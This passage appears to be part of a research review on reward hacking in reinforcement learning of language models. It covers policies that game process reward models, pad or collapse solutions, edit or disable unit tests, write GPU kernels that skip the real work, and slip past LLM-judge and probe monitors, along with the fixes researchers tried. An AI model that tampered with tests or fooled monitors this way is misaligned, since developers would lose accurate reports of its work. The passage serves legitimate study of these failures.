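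The second hack is to put the whole answer into one step. The PRM treats a double line break as the end of a step, and the policy stopped writing them. One such answer to a triangle problem gave a length of √545 instead of 30. The hack came from the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to decide whether a reward is better than usual. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total score of 0.5. A two-step answer ends up with 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and a ten-step answer with 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. They fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

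In the third, the policy barely answers, writing only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This was the most common outcome when the PRM was the only reward, and credit assignment doesn't explain it. The PRM scores each step based only on what came before, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect that this is the entire answer. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because each extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems did help.

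Even with that check, the weight on the PRM matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled that weight for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some answers that the rule checker accepted were long and highly repetitive for the first time. They tried withholding the reward from repetitive answers, which amounts to a veto. The policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed, and training still collapsed.

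### Appended problems and padded solutions

The number of steps causes trouble in other reward formulas too. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B PRM that explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. To make its training labels without answer keys, they had another model check every step 16 times and took the majority verdict. They then used this PRM in place of the answer key to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

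The version that worked used the PRM's final verdict as the reward, and an answer had to follow strict format rules to earn it. The resulting policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for a comparison run that used the answer key. So a PRM can be a good reward, and in this experiment it was a better one than the answer key. The failures came in runs that dropped the format rules or counted the steps differently.

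Without the format rules, the policy attempted the problem it was given and then appended a different one that it could solve. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and boxed that result as well. The PRM gave the response full marks. The training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. Training with an outcome reward model, which judges the answer as a whole, also collapsed, but not until about step 400. The format rules stopped this by requiring one answer, one box and nothing afterwards, which is easy to check.

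Rahman and colleagues also tried paying for the share of steps that the PRM marks as correct:

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

where *k* of the *n* steps are correct and *y* is the final verdict, 0 or 1. If one step in a five-step solution is wrong, the share is 0.8. Padding the solution to 20 steps with trivial true statements raises it to 0.95 and the reward by 0.06, without fixing the mistake. Under GRPO, even a bonus that small can decide the whole update when every answer gets the same verdict.

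The policy did learn to pad its solutions. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The later solution spends three steps explaining what the notation means. Both solutions reach the correct answer, so the padding only wasted tokens in this example. Overall, though, this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four compared. Another formula gave credit only to steps whose verdict agreed with the verdict on the whole answer. Solutions also grew longer under that formula when there was no penalty on steps, because the PRM found few of the errors in long solutions.

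A third formula, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It divides each step's score by the number of steps, and after an initial period the policy put its whole solution into a single step. The arithmetic is much the same as in the triangle example. A correct one-step answer gets one score of 1, and a correct ten-step answer gets ten scores of 0.1. If the algorithm subtracts a group average of 0.1 from each score, the single step is left with 0.9 and each of the ten steps with 0.

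If a reward depends on the number of steps, the policy can raise it by changing the step count rather than improving the mathematics. The same caution applies to the step judges developers use outside mathematics, such as for a video-editing agent.

### How much of the reward is style

A policy may also learn to write in a way that the PRM scores highly. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Reward Under Attack* by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM as the only reward. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3 or 4%.

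They then rephrased the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The untrained policy had an average score of 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, so 0.169 of the gain, or 43%, had come from wording. Rephrasing ordinary answers hardly changes a PRM's score (by 0.02 on average for the 7B version of the same PRM), so the drop is unlikely to be a side effect of the rewriting.

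Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the policy still got nearly everything wrong. The policy may have learned to write wrong mathematics that the PRM scores highly however it is worded.

Tiwari and colleagues used the second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to score each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because the sentence contains no errors, the PRM gave it a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues' policy had sometimes fooled its judge with almost the same sentence.

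Attacking the PRM before training would not have predicted this. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise a PRM's score on flawed solutions. Against Skywork's 1.5B model, the search raised the score from 0.237 to 0.954. It failed against the Qwen PRM, and they suggested that taking the minimum had protected it. But they only inserted strings into existing solutions, whereas the policy could leave the solution out.

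The study has no comparison run that used an outcome reward, so it can't show how much the PRMs lowered accuracy. AIME problems are so hard for a 1.5B model that nearly every group would have contained only wrong answers, so the policy might have learned little from an outcome reward either.

### Keeping the PRM away from the final verdict

These failures suggest limiting how much a PRM score can offset the final-answer check. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) keep the bonus but calculate it differently for wrong answers. They compute the usual advantage from the final verdict and add a weighted PRM score to it. If the answer is wrong, they first subtract the average PRM score of the wrong answers in its group. One fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 in a group whose wrong answers averaged 0.643,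 so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 68.4% on MATH-500 when trained with the outcome reward alone, 67.8% with the raw PRM bonus and 74.9% with the centred bonus. Across six benchmarks, the raw bonus was worse than no bonus on three and better on the other three, and its average was about 1.5 points higher. These results are milder than the paper's description of the raw bonus as a cause of reward hacking. The centred bonus was better than the raw one on five benchmarks and tied on the sixth.

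Centring probably helps mainly because it removes a push towards wrong answers. Without centring, if all the answers in a group are wrong and all get a positive raw bonus, training makes every one of them more likely. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every answer, but they subtract it only from wrong ones.

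VeriGate goes further and uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong. Otherwise, it uses ordinary GRPO. When the PRM is used, each step gets an advantage based on the sum of the scores from that step onwards, relative to the other steps in the group. This fallback is safer than one that checks rejected answers individually, because a wrong answer can't get a reward from the PRM while the group contains a correct one.

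Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with this method, with the outcome reward alone, and with the product of the PRM's step scores as the entire reward. They also ran versions with the gate added or removed.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| PRM product as the reward | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| PRM product with the gate | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
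| VeriGate without the gate | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

Replacing the outcome reward with the PRM cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%. Adding only the gate, with the same PRM and the same way of combining its scores, brought accuracy back to 71.00%, so most of the recovery came from restricting when the PRM counts. VeriGate's improvement over the outcome reward is much smaller, about 3 points on average over six benchmarks, and more than two-thirds of that comes from AMC.

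The damage was also nearly absent in a larger 7B policy, which scored 92.00% on GSM8K with the PRM as the reward and 92.33% with the outcome reward. Larger policies may be less prone to this hack, but the 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so limits how far a policy can change.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if a policy finds a style that raises or rescales all the summed scores for a problem equally. This rules out one kind of hack but not padding, because adding steps to an answer changes some of the sums and not others. The gate also makes the PRM the only source of the training signal on exactly the problems where there is no correct answer to compare its scores with.

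They trained policies only on the problems that GRPO had failed to solve, and graded the results with Math-Shepherd, a second PRM not used in training.

| Reward | Score from the training PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM product | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on the PRM product scored high on the PRM it was trained against and close to zero on the other, as one would expect from reward hacking. VeriGate's scores on the two PRMs were much closer together, so its policy had probably learned less that was specific to one PRM. But it solved no more of the hard problems than the policy that had hacked its reward.

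## Code: extra tests, editable test harnesses and monitors that penalise cheating

Unit tests accept a wrong program if none of them catches its mistake, so the natural second check for code is more tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether small models trained on weak tests learn to exploit them, as the collapses in mathematics might suggest. Many wrong programs earned the reward, but this hardly affected how well the models could code.

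### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In half of the runs, a program earned the reward if it passed the task's original tests, about three per task. In the other half, it had to pass the tests from MBPP+, an extension with about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds for each reward and 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as harmless.

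The extra tests replaced the original ones, so the experiment does not quite measure the effect of adding a veto. In practice the difference is small, because only about 1.4% of the programs that earned a reward from the extra tests failed the original ones.

The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 held-out tasks, all graded with extra tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower, and the 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. The additional training reward therefore came from gaps in the tests, not better programming.

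The bound is less reassuring because these policies learned so little. Training raised held-out accuracy by only about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain, and a loss just inside the 1.5-point margin would be most of it. The best estimate is still that the weak tests reduced what the policy learned by about a tenth.

The extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and judged only 47.6% to be really wrong (interval 36 to 61%). The others failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. A developer who counts every failure on a stricter test suite as a hack may therefore overestimate hacking by a factor of two. The share judged wrong was initially 69% but fell as the audit found more faults in the tests.

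### Why the policy did not exploit the gaps

False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% at the end, so their share did not clearly change. Zhang then trained two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, for 800 steps and again found no increase. The evidence against an increase is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, where the experiment would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.

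The most likely reason is that each gap in the tests was specific to one task. In mathematics, a single bracket or the words "Thought Process:" worked on almost any problem, so the policy could reuse what it learned from each success. For code, suppose the three tests for a sorting task never include a repeated number. A program that drops duplicates would pass, but dropping duplicates would earn no reward on the next task.

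Zhang's data fit this explanation. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one that worked. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistake. When Zhang filtered their programs with the original tests, in 9 of 11 cases the typical wrong output was at least as common as it was after training. Training seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected without teaching new ones.

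GRPO also did little to favour wrong programs over correct ones, since all accepted programs in a group get the same advantage. The update reinforces wrong programs alone only when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups that had any accepted program. Honest work was also rewarded often, since about half of the policy's programs passed both sets of tests.

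It was also easy to predict before training which tasks would have the highest shares of false positives. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the task's share of false positives during training.

These policies were all small, and the programs were short. A stronger policy on longer tasks may find gaps that recur. In Rajan's audit of code environments, wrong patches passed on at least a quarter of the tasks, so there are many gaps to find.

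### Tests the policy can edit

If the policy can change the tests, one exploit works on every task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment to study this. The policy has to combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It works with two files, one containing the problem and its answer and the other the test. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, but also by altering it or disabling the test. A separate program, which the policy can't change, measures the true reward by checking the answer against the original numbers.

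Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they could have used the loophole throughout.

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, so the researchers tried this next. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it sometimes tampered with the test instead. Those solutions passed, so the filter kept them, and they made up about 1.2% of the final set, or fewer than 200 examples.

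That was enough to cause hacking in two of the six models that had resisted it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but their hacking rates later peaked at 80 to 90%. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B hacked heavily and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all.

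In a further experiment, hacks made up 5, 10 or 20% of a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. Hacking started earlier when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45 to 52% with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case. That model hacked far more after fine-tuning on 100 hacks among 2,000 examples than after fine-tuning on nearly 200 among 15,599. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than the number, although the smaller set also contained far fewer honest examples.

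The examples may also have taught a particular hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been shown o4-mini's solutions, hacked almost entirely by disabling the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not been shown them, hacked only by altering the problem. The models also differ in size, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares policies in the same environment, this time with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. A policy trained on the editable test quickly learned to exploit it. Another policy also received a score from a learned model that judged how closely its outputs resembled the demonstrations. This policy hacked very little and solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the true reward. The score helped, probably because 90% of the demonstrations were honest. If most had been hacks, it could well have encouraged hacking.

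### Hacking that fails and then returns

Most of the models in the Countdown experiment could earn reward honestly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied what happens when honest reward is hard to earn. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (a 4B model from Microsoft) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. In some runs, the policy could overwrite the function that tested its program, although the prompt did not instruct it to.

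From the start, both models tried to replace the tests. For about ten steps this mostly failed, because the replacement tests still checked something and the models' own programs couldn't pass them. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems but solved few of them, and from about step 25 they returned to replacing the tests, now with ones that checked nothing. This happened in all five seeds for both models.

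Wu and Tang suspected that the policy returned to hacking because honest reward was scarce. To test this, they first trained on easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, went back to hacking. They then limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 of 256 outputs. Hacking took over sooner at lower limits. The second test is better evidence because it changes the supply of honest reward without changing the problems.

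They also added an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which penalised any output that seemed to exploit the evaluator. They ran it with the loophole open and closed, so this case has comparison runs for both settings. In the table, the hacking rate comes from tests the trained policy could edit, and accuracy comes from tests it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacking | Phi-4-mini, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy |
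|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Protected tests and judge | 2.9% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Editable tests | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Editable tests and judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |

Editable tests did far more damage than weak tests in Zhang's experiment. The judge recovered about half of the lost accuracy for both models and lowered accuracy almost not at all when there was no loophole. Wu and Tang did somewhat better with a penalty based on the policy's internal activations, which cut hacking to 24.9% and 15.1%. But protecting the tests worked better than either the judge or the penalty and, as Wu and Tang point out, is also simpler.

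### Penalising or screening out what a monitor flags

A benchmark with the same kind of loophole compares several monitors. The policy is Qwen3-4B, trained for 200 steps on LeetCode problems, with three runs per setting. Before training, it tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its outputs. With the loophole open and no monitor, it learned to hack within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained policies hacked 79% of the time. Policies trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time.

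The benchmark tests two responses to a flagged output, a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracts as much reward as a correct program earns, so it roughly cancels any reward the output received. Screening drops the output from the update, so the policy learns nothing from it.

There are four kinds of monitor. The first runs the real tests and never makes a mistake. The second is the same monitor with some verdicts flipped at random, which lowers its accuracy to 90% or 70%. The third is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The fourth is an LLM judge, again Claude Haiku 4.5.

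| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Real tests, some verdicts flipped | 90% or 70% | At 90%, one of three runs hacked (15% on average) | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacking | One run hacked |
| LLM judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs hacked |

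Penalties prevented hacking better than screening did. Screening denies a hack any reward but doesn't push the policy away from it. Even with a perfect monitor, screening kept correct programs that also replaced the tests, and the policy replaced tests more and more often.

Penalties did more harm than screening when the monitor was wrong. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with a penalty solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than those trained with screening. The LLM judge caught 85 to 95% of hacks, but it also flagged so many legitimate programs that only about half of its verdicts were right. Policies trained with it were clearly worse at programming than those trained with the probe or the real tests. The monitor that ran the real tests did no such harm. Policies trained with it solved more problems than those trained with the loophole closed, for unclear reasons.

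Overall accuracy did not predict which monitor would work. The probe, at about 80%, prevented hacking in every penalty run, while the monitor with 90% accuracy let one run through. The size of the penalty helps explain that failure. If a passing program earns *R*, the penalty is *P*, and the monitor flags a fraction *q* of hacks, then on average a hack earns more than an honest failure by

$$R - qP$$

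In this benchmark *R* and *P* were both 3 and *q* was 0.9, so a hack was still worth 0.3 more than an honest failure. This gave the policy an incentive to hack on problems it couldn't solve. The penalty has to exceed *R*/*q*, or 3.33 here, to remove that incentive, but a larger penalty also penalises honest programs more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake.

The formula doesn't explain every result. The LLM judge also missed some hacks, yet hacking did not rise sharply in the runs that used it as a penalty. With three runs per setting, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

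The same judge model was less effective for Wu and Tang, whose policies still hacked 24 to 32% of the time even with the penalty. They asked the judge only whether an output seemed to exploit the evaluator, while the benchmark's prompt described the kinds of tampering to look for. The policies also differed, so the prompt may not explain the weaker result. More generally, penalising what a monitor flags can leave cheating that is harder to detect.

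### GPU kernels that pass without doing the work

The loopholes described so far were deliberate, but policies trained to write GPU kernels have also found many unintended ones. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. The verifier compares the kernel's output with that of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and often rewards speed as well.

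A policy can produce the right output without writing a useful kernel. The policy in *Kevin* (2025) sometimes copied the reference program, which is always correct but gives no speedup. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including kernels that do no real work and kernels whose results the program ignores. Some of the policies in *CUDA-L1* (2025) caused the timer to record falsely short times, and the developers found these hacks only after training had begun.

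Developers have mostly responded by adding vetoes. Kevin's veto gave no reward to any program that contained certain strings, which also rejects legitimate programs that contain them. *AutoTriton* (2025) required each program to contain the marker that declares a kernel in Triton, a language for writing kernels. Compared with a run without the rule, the number of invalid programs fell from 18 to 5 on one benchmark and from 25 to 6 on another. But the rule checks only that a kernel is present, and the paper acknowledges that a policy can still hack it.

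*TritonRL* (2025) measured how often this happened. Woo, Zhu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model with and without a stricter check, in which a rule and an LLM judge looked for programs that leave the main computation to PyTorch. They also trained their own models with this check in the reward, starting from Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B. The tasks come from KernelBench, where Level 1 asks for single operations and Level 2 for several combined. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was correct.

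| Model | Level 1, without strict check | Level 1, with strict check | Level 2, without strict check | Level 2, with strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 solutions, before RL | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 solutions, after RL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS solutions, before RL | 73% | 64% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS solutions, after RL | 78% | 76% | 30% | 23% |

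AutoTriton's success on Level 2 almost disappears under the strict check. Woo and colleagues also found that it wrote programs of this kind more often than its base model did, so its training made the problem worse. However, no run separates the effect of the syntax rule from those of fine-tuning and the rest of the reward.

Reinforcement learning with the strict check raised the share of genuinely solved tasks in every case. On Level 1 it also nearly closed the gap between the two measures. On Level 2, the model that started from DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a gap of 54 points both before and after. The model that started from GPT-OSS's solutions had a gap of only 12 points before any reinforcement learning. As with o4-mini's solutions in the Countdown environment, the examples a policy saw earlier had a large effect on how it later cheated. (The reinforcement learning used only Level 1 tasks,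 which may be why it did so little for the gap on Level 2.)

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a stricter check helps training. Its check runs the program, records which kernels the processor executes, and rejects the program if there are none. An 8B model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while one trained with it kept improving well beyond that. In a 14B model trained with the check, hacking fell from about 20% to about 3%. Those two figures come from the same check, so they leave out any hacks it can't detect.

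The policy then satisfied the check by writing a real kernel for a trivial part of the task, such as a final sum, and leaving the rest to PyTorch. In one example the kernel accounted for well under 1% of the running time. The share of programs at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps.

Liu and colleagues responded with a bonus:

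$$r = c\,(1 + u + p)$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, *u* is the speedup, capped at 3, and *p* is the share of the running time spent in the policy's own kernels. Because *c* multiplies everything, a wrong program gets no bonus, which was not true of the step-score bonuses that went wrong in mathematics. The researchers also dropped most of the programs with a low *p* from training. The share of programs with a speedup of at least 1.2 then rose substantially.

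Research teams differ on whether a trivial kernel counts as a hack. Liu and colleagues counted 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs on Level 2 as correct and at least as fast as the reference, while Woo and colleagues counted 1% of the same tasks as solved, even with ten attempts at each. Most of the difference probably comes from programs that contain a kernel for one small step, which Liu's team accepts and Woo's team rejects.

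### Tests written by a model

Instead of writing more tests by hand, a developer can train a model to write them, but then the reward for writing tests can be hacked too. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests. It warns against rewarding a test whenever all correct programs pass it, since a test that accepts everything would always earn the reward. It uses this reward instead:

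$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Here *p<sub>u</sub>* is the probability that the test is right, *p<sub>01</sub>* is the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and *p<sub>00</sub>* is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If correct programs pass all right tests and fail all wrong ones, μ is the probability that a correct program passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. This difference is Youden's index for the test. A test that accepts everything has *p<sub>u</sub>* = 1 and *p<sub>01</sub>* = 1, so it scores 0. The method still needs some trusted tests to tell which programs are correct.

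*Code-A1* (2026) identifies a different problem with using one model to write both programs and tests. If the model can see the program it is testing, it can write trivial tests that the program will pass, and the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Hiding the program prevents this, but the tests become generic and miss bugs specific to that program. Code-A1 therefore trains two separate models. The test writer can see the program and earns reward for valid tests that the program fails, so it gains nothing from easy tests. At every model size tried, the programming models trained this way did better than models trained on human-written tests or on tests they wrote themselves.

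## Vision: a step judge for a video-editing agent, and auxiliary rewards for charts and images

Developers can check a program by running it, but they have no test suite for whether a film trailer works. When they train models on images and video, they therefore rely more on LLM judges and on rough measures such as word overlap. The best-documented case is a video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, where Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) added a judge that scored every turn of the agent's work. Keeping the judge's weight constant produced a worse policy than training without the judge, while reducing the weight to zero partway through training produced the best policy.

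### Four editing tasks and a judge for each turn

The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They used 716 for training and kept 81 for testing, drawn from six films not used in training. Each task takes a short stretch of a trailer and covers one stage of an editor's work.

| Task | What the agent does | Source of the score | Average turns before training |
|---|---|---|---|
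| Content Selection | Picks the trailer's shots from 21 to 36 candidates | Overlap with the real selection | 22 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | Agreement with the real order | 15 |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 40% timing, 60% LLM judge | 22 |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed picture edit | LLM judge only | 87 |

The agent has at most 100 turns, and in each turn it can call tools that show frames, analyse audio or run commands. The outcome reward is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the files the agent delivers. A missing or malformed file earns 0. When scoring requires a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the edit.

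The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers trained for 50 updates with eight attempts at each task. In the comparison run they used GRPO with the outcome reward alone. In the other runs, a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the agent's actions and the tools' output and gave each turn +1, 0 or −1. It did this three times, and the average became the turn's score. The advantage of turn *t* in attempt *i* was then

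$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>*<sup>out</sup> is the usual advantage from the outcome reward, *r<sub>i,t</sub>* is the judge's score, and μ<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub> are the mean and sample standard deviation of the scores at the same turn across all attempts, including this one. The weight λ was 0.5. The judge's bonus enters after normalisation and the formula does not sum scores over turns, so the policy can't earn a larger bonus just by taking more steps, as some policies did in mathematics.

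The scores below average four attempts at each test task.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| With judge, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| With judge, weight decayed to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

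(The fixed-weight score for Narrative Sequencing is worked out from the other scores in its row.)

Adding the judge at a fixed weight removed about 60% of the improvement from the outcome reward alone. On Content Selection, the policy did worse than the untrained model. It scored 0.482, about the same as an agent that submits every candidate shot (0.478).

### How inspection crowded out the result

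Before training, the model looked at few images given that it was editing video, and in 7% of attempts it looked at none, so it made sense to use a judge that encouraged inspection. The judge gave +1 for new, relevant information that the agent's observations supported, for a correction the agent had verified, or for an edit that clearly advanced the task.

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts cut off |
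|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| With judge, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| With judge, weight decayed to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

After update 30 of the fixed-weight run, the judge's scores continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The policy kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or context before it committed to a result. The 44.1% of attempts that ended this way account for much of the drop in outcome reward. Some of them probably scored above zero, because the environment collects any file the agent has already written.

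Zhao, Cao and Hu suggest that the policy overused behaviour that had helped it at first. The judge's rules make this plausible. The judge gave 0 for routine file operations and for a valid answer file without evidence of progress. It penalised repetition only when the agent ran the same shell command and got the same output three turns in a row, so the agent could keep inspecting the same clip in slightly different ways without a penalty.

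Comparing attempts turn by turn may have further discouraged finishing. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of the eight attempts inspect something new and earn +1, while the eighth writes its answer file and earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the turn that writes the answer gets a judge advantage of −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. Training then discourages that turn unless the attempt's outcome advantage is above 1.24. Nobody has tested how often this happened in the real run.

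### Removing the judge partway through

In the third run, the weight stayed at 0.5 up to update 20 and then fell according to

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

where *u* is the number of the update. It was already down to 0.0625 at update 25 and stayed at zero from update 30.

This run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two policies had the same history until then. Comparing them is therefore a good way to judge the effect of the later weight, even though there is only one run of each. The policy kept much of what it had learned from the judge, but it nearly always finished. It still viewed about 130 images per attempt, and it wrote 1,035 characters of reasoning per turn, compared with 618 for the policy trained on the outcome reward alone.

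The advantage over the outcome reward alone, 0.447 against 0.413, is less certain. It also rests on one training run of each, and nearly all of it comes from Fine Cut. On that task Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies the whole score in both training and testing, so the experiment has no independent oracle to detect a policy that has learned to raise that judge's scores without editing better. The evidence that the fixed weight does harm doesn't have this problem, because Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing are scored without a judge.

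The researchers also chose the schedule after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A developer without such a run would have to watch the outcome reward and the share of unfinished attempts to know when to reduce the weight. It is also unclear whether reducing the weight gradually matters, because the researchers didn't try switching the judge off all at once or using a smaller weight from the start.

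### Why the longest task benefited

Even at the fixed weight, the judge raised the Fine Cut score from 0.201 to 0.239. Zhao, Cao and Hu think this is because long attempts mix good and bad turns, which a single outcome reward can't tell apart. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash label every turn in one round of the untrained model's attempts. It labeled 17% of turns good and 36% bad on Fine Cut, compared with 43 to 55% good and 9 to 12% bad on the other three tasks. But the same model supplied the step scores, so its labels can't confirm that those scores were accurate.

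The judge may also have done less damage on Fine Cut because it added less extra work there. The fixed-weight policy took 85 turns on average on Fine Cut, about 30% more than the 65 taken by the policy trained on the outcome reward alone. On the three shorter tasks, the judge at least doubled the number of turns, for example from 32 to 85 on Narrative Sequencing and from 38 to 85 on Rough Cut. Both explanations could be right. With only one long task type, the experiment can't show that step judges generally help on long tasks.

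### Charts: a length reward and filler

Most vision tasks need only one answer, so a policy can't run out of turns, but it can still pad its response. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to answer questions about charts. The basic reward gave one point for the correct answer, one for the required format and, to encourage reasoning, one for a response of 150 to 400 tokens. The policy sometimes padded its response with blank lines or repeated the same step several times. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can make the policy collapse suddenly early in training and never recover.

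They repaired the length reward in two ways. They gave half a point to a response of 100 tokens, so the policy could lengthen its reasoning gradually, and they gave no length reward to a response with more than five line breaks in a row. The second change addresses blank lines but not repeated steps, so only the first change discourages those. They don't report how often the padding occurred or the results of a run without the length reward, so the size of the harm is unknown.

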